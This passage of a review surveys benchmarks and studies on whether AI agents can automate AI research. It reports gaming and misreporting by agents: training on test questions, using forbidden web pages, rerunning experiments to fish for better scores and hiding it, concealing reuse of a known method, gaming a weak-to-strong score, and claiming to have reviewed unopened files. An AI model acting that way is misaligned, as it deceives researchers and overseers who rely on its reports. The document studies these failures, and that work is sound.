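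These scores are now out of date, and later ones are hard to compare with them. Because a full run is expensive, some later studies use PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses it on a small set of the papers with a one-hour limit. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test in the same scaffold, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated. A high Code-Dev score is evidence that an agent can write plausible research code, but not that it can get the experiments to work.

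### Rerunning a study is much easier

An agent's task is far simpler when it is given the authors' code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science whose code and data are public. At the hardest of three levels, the agent must install the right software, work out which command to run and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It passes only if every answer is right.

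The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, passed 21% of the hardest tasks. GPT-4o later scored 4.1% on PaperBench, even though PaperBench gives partial credit. The two benchmarks use different papers and scaffolds, so the gap only roughly indicates how much harder it is to rebuild a study than to rerun it.

CORE-Bench still looked difficult in autumn 2025, with GPT-5 passing 26.7% of its hardest tasks in the benchmark's own scaffold (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). By June 2026 the best agent passed all of the hardest tasks in a corrected version, and the next four passed 97.4%, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a file left over from an earlier run that contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these faults.

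Part of the apparent leap was again due to scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the tasks when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and 51% in the benchmark's own scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial with 20 papers, in which people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone.

Real studies may be harder to rerun than the ones in CORE-Bench. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that the benchmark draws only on projects already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such projects deliberately, because they wanted to test whether agents can run working code. But they also found that outside researchers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers in a 2022 challenge, even with the code and data. Lab engineers who want to build on someone else's published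 method will often encounter papers that can't be fully reproduced.

### Public solutions in the training data

Winners of Kaggle contests often publish their methods, and language models train on public web pages. A model might therefore do well on MLE-bench because it has memorised a solution, a problem known as contamination. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce rows from the dataset for Kaggle's well-known Titanic contest.

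They looked for signs of this in three ways. First, they used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' code with the 50 top public solutions to each contest, and found no copying in the submissions that won medals. Second, they measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each contest by the probability it assigned to the words of the contest's web page and most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on contests it knew well. Third, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

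This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but GPT-4o won so few medals that memory can't have helped it much. A stronger model may be better at recalling and using a winning idea without copying any code, and Chan and colleagues give no assurance about later models. Engineers ordinarily look up what has worked before, so using a known idea is legitimate, but it helps little with a problem that nobody outside the company has seen.

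PaperBench has the same weakness. The original code for almost all of its 20 papers is online. Agents may not open it, but Starace and colleagues caught them using forbidden pages in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero. The ban also cannot stop a model from remembering code it saw in training. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to have affected the models of early 2025, but warned that it could affect later ones. The papers have now been public for more than two years, so a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret.

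### Post-training a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. This is much closer to what frontier labs do than Kaggle tasks such as predicting whether pizza requests will succeed. An agent gets one of four small open models, one of seven tests on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours with one H100, a powerful GPU. It has to find its own training data and write all the code.

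In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. Its first training job used about 200,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent then cut the number of examples to 20,000, found a missing file that was breaking the evaluation, and ran one more round of training at the end. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37%. The run cost less than $5 in model usage, plus GPU rental.

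In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions post-trained by the models' makers scored 51.1%. Showing the small models a few worked examples, without any post-training, raised the average to 18.1%, so most agents had achieved little more than good prompting could.

The agents' models did beat the makers' own versions in a few cases. One agent got Gemma to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to do well on one test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had post-trained.

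Progress since then has been fast. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four small models, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The official version scored 44.8%, so the agent closed 79% of the gap, while the best agent in March had closed 36% across all four models. The agent's version beat the official one at function calling, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2% for the official version. A judge's taste in prose is a much vaguer training target than a correct function call, which is easy to check.

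### What OpenAI still reports

OpenAI still uses a version of MLE-bench but has dropped PaperBench. The system card for GPT-5.5, the document on tests and safety released with the model in April 2026, gives results on 30 of the Kaggle contests and does not include PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

The Kaggle test had also changed by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised set of 72 problems, in which contests from 2025 and 2026 replace those that had become too easy or uninformative. The newer contests reduce the risk of contamination, at least for a while. Agents can now make up to three submissions and see their scores. OpenAI now ranks each agent's solution against a set of strong solutions it generated using extra computing power, instead of against the human leaderboard. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but the ranking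 no longer shows how they compare with people. OpenAI considers the revised version closer to saturation than the original.

The same system card includes a shortened PostTrainBench with five hours per task, in which an agent gets full marks for matching the official version of the small model. Another test, which has no public solutions that could inflate scores, uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that took its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on it, up from 50.5% for GPT-5.5.

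That was still below the score OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level it defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

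## How agents fare on unpublished research and under expert review

Current models may have memorized the papers in PaperBench, and the benchmark's AI judge misgrades about one item in six. Some researchers have therefore chosen questions whose answers can't have been in the model's training data, and others have had experts grade the work. These studies are slow and expensive, so they cover far fewer tasks than most benchmarks, but they come closer to testing whether a researcher could give an agent a whole project and use the result.

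### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asks agents to invent a training method as good as one that people invented recently. The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper.

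Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide whether the idea had worked. Epoch AI then compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company short of chips. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. According to the full report by Owen (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, which is negligible.

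Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When their ideas didn't work, the agents reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary a little by chance from run to run. If they typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about one and a half points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

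Someone had to find the gains from reruns before Epoch AI could exclude them. A researcher who accepted either write-up without checking it might have used more GPU time on a method that didn't work.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't say so in its write-up, and at one point it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

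Those later runs are a reasonable test of execution but a weak test of invention, because knowing which method works removes the step that Owen's interviewees considered so important. An engineer with that knowledge still has to find the right settings and tell a bug from a bad idea, and the agents had trouble with that too.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human innovation, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many attempts to improve post-training fail, and those usually go unpublished. An expert with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have failed to match it too. The result shows that these agents can't reliably produce a good new method on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher at a lab.

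### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent wrote its own paper trying to answer it, and an author of the original paper graded the result like a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

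One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that can each be controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make TabPFN less accurate, and show why the design depends on how TabPFN works.

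The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, money for GPUs and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to patch a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft, but not to rescue an experiment. This surprised the collaborators, since nine of the eleven whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

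The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and settled on a direction far too early. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that nobody could build a better alarm from TabPFN's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

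The TabPFN agent did produce an alarm that relied only on the model's predictions. On artificial data, the alarm beat two published methods, scoring 0.76 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect alarm gets 1. On real data it scored 0.60, and the paper didn't compare it with the published methods there.

Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When a more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

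Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate as the AI. This result therefore doesn't show that AI can already judge research and only needs to act on its judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor result. This agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for a proper test of its best idea. Like the first agent, it made no new contribution.

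Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Even without these possible biases, it seems unlikely that a paper scored 1 or 2 would have been accepted. The comparison is less fair on time, because the original authors had worked on their papers for months. More time might not have helped the agents, which left so much of their budget unused, but nobody tested that.

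It is also unclear how much the companies depend on this sort of research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that progress at the frontier may come largely from improving scores on well-defined measures. In that case, an agent that fails at writing a NeurIPS paper could still speed up a lab a great deal.

### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

Researchers spend most of their week on work other than inventing methods, so Epoch AI also tested models on its own everyday tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the output with the rubrics it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means it would be happy to automate the task.

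*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

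The code for that experiment presumably ran without errors, so an automatic test might have passed it, but a researcher who looked at a few of the empty answers would have seen the problem in minutes.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have models check each other.

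Agents can average 82% without finishing any tasks because a task usually has many requirements. An agent with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real failures are probably not independent, because one bad early decision can make an agent miss several requirements.

For the same reason, 82% doesn't mean that the agent saves 82% of an employee's time. The items it misses may be the hard ones, and someone has to find them. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once models can do them makes scores on the remaining tasks a poor guide to how much of the whole job AI can do.

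### Would a maintainer merge the code?

In software projects, the expert reviewers are the maintainers, who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. They may reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates existing work or will cause trouble later.

METR compared this standard with automatic tests in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand could be merged as written. Even those that passed lacked adequate tests or documentation, or had other quality problems. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time a person needed to do a task from scratch. The agent's work could therefore still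 have saved time, but far less than passing the tests would suggest.

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench problems by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can be inconsistent or change their standards, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They approved 68% of those, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

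After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores. The agents couldn't revise their work in response to maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would, and METR did not present the result as a basic limit on their abilities. A round or two of feedback might fix many of the problems, but it would take up the maintainer's time.

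The coding company Cognition has since built this standard into a benchmark, FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent gets a real project and one hard problem to fix. Grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. The rubric covers whether the change does what it should, breaks anything else, has clean code and follows the project's conventions.

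Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. This is much better than METR's first study would suggest, given that Cognition picks hard problems. But Cognition sells coding agents, and Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, says it doesn't have enough information to judge the quality of FrontierCode 1.1.

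A rubric written in advance also can't cover everything a maintainer would notice when reading the code. At an AI company, someone reviewing a change to the training code may know that another team is about to replace that part of it, or that a similar change caused a training run to fail last year.

### When agents beat the researchers

Anthropic got a very different result in April 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen and colleagues. The problem comes from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do nearly as well as it would have done with correct labels. Researchers measure this as

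share of gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem, starting from promising methods in earlier work, and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% after about 800 hours of combined work. In the example above, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%.

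The agents went beyond routine engineering by proposing their own methods and deciding which to pursue. They also had considerable advantages. People had chosen the problem and written the program that scored each attempt, so an agent could find out whether an idea had worked without interpreting anything. Kirgis and colleagues therefore list this experiment among the tasks that a program can verify. The agents also worked many more hours than the two researchers and could run many attempts at once. Some tried to game the score, for example by finding ways to get the right answers without using the weak model.

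The agents' best method carried over well to new mathematics problems but recovered only about half of the gap on coding. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents' experiments had used much smaller open models, and the method may have suited those models and datasets in particular.

Many methods published by human researchers also stop working at larger scale. But a method doesn't improve a lab's models until it works on the ones the lab actually trains. So the 97% is strong evidence that agents can search quickly for ideas when the results are easy to score, but weak evidence about how much sooner Anthropic's next model will arrive.

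Agents did badly on InnovationEval even though it also gave them a measure to improve, possibly because each full test of a post-training method takes a lot of GPU time, so they could try fewer ideas. They were also held to a higher standard, because SDPO was a finished research result, while Anthropic's researchers had only a week.

### Which abilities fail first

In these studies, the agents mainly had trouble when a first experiment gave a disappointing or unclear result and they had to decide whether the idea was wrong, the test was too small or the code had a bug. The TabPFN agent dropped ideas after poor tests, and Fable 5.1 dropped a method that was known to work. Choosing ideas and checking results are hard to separate here, because an agent that misreads its experiments will make bad choices about what to try next. The agents rarely failed at writing code or running experiments,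 and they didn't lack initial ideas.

How accurately agents report their results varies more. The agents in InnovationEval inflated their results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating and were surprised by how readily their agents gave up attractive claims. In five cases a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. Perhaps the findings differ because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score.

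Agents also misreport more ordinary work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs (roughly half of all runs) it didn't tell the user. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that had looked at every file.

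The rate of serious cases in everyday use seems to be much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two figures measure different things, since Zhang counted only severe cases and Smyth and colleagues chose a task that invites skipping. At 2%, a company whose agents run many thousands of sessions a day would still get many false reports, with no obvious sign to distinguish them from accurate ones.

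Errors like these reduce the time that agents save. Suppose a project takes a researcher T hours alone. If an agent does it instead, the researcher spends c hours checking the result, finds it usable with probability q and otherwise does the project from scratch. The expected time is then

c + (1 − q) × T

For a 40-hour project with six hours of checking and a 50% chance of success, the expected time is 26 hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. If unreliable reports increase checking to 16 hours, the expected time rises to 36 hours and the gain nearly disappears. With six hours of checking and a 90% chance of success, it falls to ten hours, a fourfold gain. The formula leaves out partly useful work, such as a good literature review in a bad paper, and assumes that the researcher catches every serious error. An undetected wrong result can waste far more than 40 hours if other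 people build on it.

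## AI contributions to public optimisation contests

Expert reviewers are expensive, and they can disagree about whether a piece of research is any good. Some public contests avoid both problems by having entrants work on the same program and try to improve a single number. The code for every improvement is published, so anyone can compare the pace of progress before and after agents joined. If entrants remember how long they worked, it is also possible to estimate roughly how many hours each improvement took. Because people have already put hundreds of hours into the program, an agent can't do well just by fixing obvious inefficiencies.

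### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They must reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error, to 3.28 on web text not used in training. That loss is equivalent to guessing each token (a word or part of one) from about 27 equally likely options. Entrants can change the model's design, the way it learns and the low-level code.

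The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, according to a METR analysis published in April 2026.

Times vary between machines, so an entrant reruns the current record and then times the new version on the same hardware. The maintainer checks the difference and subtracts it from the official record. In one case METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's rerun took 86.74. The new version took 86.22 seconds, an improvement of 0.52, so the official record became 85.58. Entrants also have to show that the model didn't reach the target loss by luck.

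The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training), which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon to train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, according to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). The speedrun's model has only 124 million weights, but it learns from similar text in much the same way, so a better optimiser can help both. METR expects that tricks that only work at small scale won't carry over to larger models.

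### Four records with an AI credit

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The size of each step comes from the record history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Record | Agent | Main change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | More efficient training across several GPUs | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Several GPU operations merged into one | 0.9% |
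| 69 | Aster | Better use of GPU memory | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training | 1.3% |

AI agents contributed to 4 of the 46 records from number 32 to number 77. Together, these four records cut the time by about 3.8%, or about 6% of the total speed-up over that stretch, measured on a logarithmic scale.

METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate in depth, and all of them came from existing work. But recent human records are similar, so METR didn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Shallow ideas can also produce large gains, as when one human entrant made training 30% faster mostly by switching to a newly released software library. Station found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored one of its settings.

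The teams behind the agents haven't disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computing power they used or how closely people directed the work, so we can't work out what it took to set the four records. We can estimate how long the same improvements would have taken people, using METR's July estimate of about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement. At that rate, all four together would have taken about 60 hours, or a week and a half of one person's time.

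### The expenditure horizon

METR needed that rate for what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a program by the same amount. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

To estimate the human effort behind each improvement, METR interviewed two of the most active speedrunners. They recalled spending about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that added up to a 9.8% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code, and scaled up the results because they were lower than the contributors' own estimates. Its final estimate was 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

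METR's count of hours may be far too low, because it leaves out roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that METR did count.

For the agent's side, METR lets it work on the current program and records its spending on model calls and GPU time. METR then reruns the agent's improvements to check that they are real. If A(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after it has spent x dollars, and c is what a 1% improvement costs in human labour, the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

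A(x) = x / c

Suppose an agent makes the program 1.2% faster for $1,500 and then finds nothing more. A person with $1,500 would make it 0.6% faster, so the agent is ahead at that budget. The person would need $3,000 to match the agent's 1.2%, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. With $10,000 the person would reach 4%, while the agent would still be at 1.2%.

METR tested six models starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of about zero because their apparent gains disappeared in METR's reruns. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest of the six at $3,300. GPT-5.5's final program was about 1% faster and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5% faster, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. METR estimates that people would have achieved the same gains for $2,500 to $3,750.

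The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would cost less without changing the largest speed-up much.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have merged about 70% of them, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the agent found by studying how long each part of a training step took. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which is of little use for other models. Some changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, worked only because they were tuned to that exact target.

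The dollar figures are much less certain than the speed-ups. Opus 4.8's horizon is $14,400 if a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, but only $120 if it costs them $1,000, because a person would then overtake the agent almost at once. The agent makes the program only about 1.5% faster on either assumption.

### Why a second run adds little

An agent that finds $3,000 worth of improvements for $1,500 might not find $6,000 worth if it is run twice. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain why by comparing optimisation to picking apples. A robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches, so once it has stripped them, a second robot of the same height is of little use.

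Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The share left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

where the first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, one run picks 90% of those, and no people are working. The first run collects 27% of the apples on the tree. The second collects 90% of the remaining 3%, or 2.7%, and no number of further runs will get past 30%.

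A better model can achieve better results, so it brings another burst of progress, which also fades. Standard economic models of automated research instead predict a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that frequent releases could make the bursts look like smooth progress, and that each human discovery may open up new work for agents. Agents could sustain progress without people if each doubling of their time horizon led to more than one doubling in the next generation.

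Any upper limit on what current agents can achieve is a guess. Cunningham and Shetty's essay values agents' improvements to a heavily optimised program at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

Experiments on another version of the speedrun give some support to the apple-picking account. This version counts training steps instead of seconds, and entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents running on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. But the agents relied heavily on methods that people had recently published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

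Prime Intellect later tested 18 models without internet access, as reported in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to a human result of 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed only 39%, so METR's July figures may well understate what newer models can do. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models had similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to ideas that had failed earlier.

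The apple-picking account would be less plausible if agents kept producing original ideas, or if repeated runs kept adding as much as the first. Fable 5's run shows neither pattern, but it also shows no hard limit. The agent saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Some of its late gains came from pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped in combination. The equation leaves out such gains because it treats every improvement as independent of the others.

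### No clear acceleration by August

If agents were contributing a lot, either alone or by helping people, public records should be improving faster than before. In August 2026 METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in seven long-running series, including the nanoGPT speedrun, the time needed to train an image classifier, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best compression of a large Wikipedia file. It found no clear acceleration in any of them.

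Computer security looked very different. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August. METR also found some acceleration in mathematics, though it is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, but that count doesn't measure their quality.

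METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent much more on using AI to look for security flaws, or models may be better suited to finding them. AI companies may be keeping their optimisations secret. The optimisation data may also be too poor to show a change. The difference may also come from how progress is counted, since a minor security flaw adds as much to the total as a serious one, while a speedrun entry has to improve on everything before it.

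Some of the seven series could not have shown much about AI's contribution. The compression record had not improved since 2023, and one series consists of annual software releases with no figure yet for 2026. The nanoGPT series is more informative, but it doesn't separate human work from AI work very well. METR thinks unreported AI help could conceivably account for some of the faster progress from late 2025.

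One entry has since cut the nanoGPT record from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and in October Brunborg cut it to 6.7, a larger proportional reduction than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. Brunborg's method uses the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most likely next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

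At the rate METR measured, a cut of that size would have taken about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. It seems more likely that the hours needed for a 1% improvement vary enormously and that METR measured them during a period of slow progress. The gain may also help a lab less than it appears to, since a large model can already memorise much of the repeated text that the hints help with.

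### AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover and unreported failures

METR was puzzled by the lack of acceleration because there have been some impressive successes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best versions, sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%. That reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is worth a lot of money in a frontier training run. By Amdahl's law, that code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could save little time overall.

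TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. Its developers reported beating the best known result on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at very little cost. The improvement was more than 15% for a GPU program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the engineers who set that problem found TTT-Discover's strategy similar to the best human ones, "but executed better".

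These gains are real, but we can't infer from them how often agents succeed. Developers choose which problems to attempt, and they are more likely to announce a record than a failed search. The TTT-Discover paper does report success on all five problems attempted, but five are too few to predict how the method would do on the thousands of programs an AI company runs. After a 15% gain on one program, a larger budget also might not produce another.

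The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his agent tried roughly 700 changes to the training code for a small language model over about two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, these reduced training time by about 11%. Karpathy hadn't found them by hand, and the work needed little human time, but this code had received much less attention than the nanoGPT speedrun code.

### What contests miss about work inside a lab

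Labs have good reasons to keep their best optimisations secret. In November 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that describes its "compute multipliers" as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy. These are improvements that get more out of the same chips. The statement adds that the multipliers "stack". This can be true even if one agent working on one program has diminishing returns, because a company can combine gains from many parts of its work. If the labs' own discoveries are speeding up, public records won't show it. METR, an outside organisation, has therefore used internal data from Anthropic to assess how fast that company's models are improving.

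Outsiders may also be using less helpful models. METR points out that Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help develop frontier models. Anthropic's own researchers presumably don't face the same limits.

Contests also mostly fail to measure the value of people and agents working together. The expenditure horizon measures only what an agent achieves alone, while an engineer at a lab can suggest a direction, stop a hopeless search and choose which changes to keep. Some recent human records may come from this kind of teamwork, but the public history doesn't show which.

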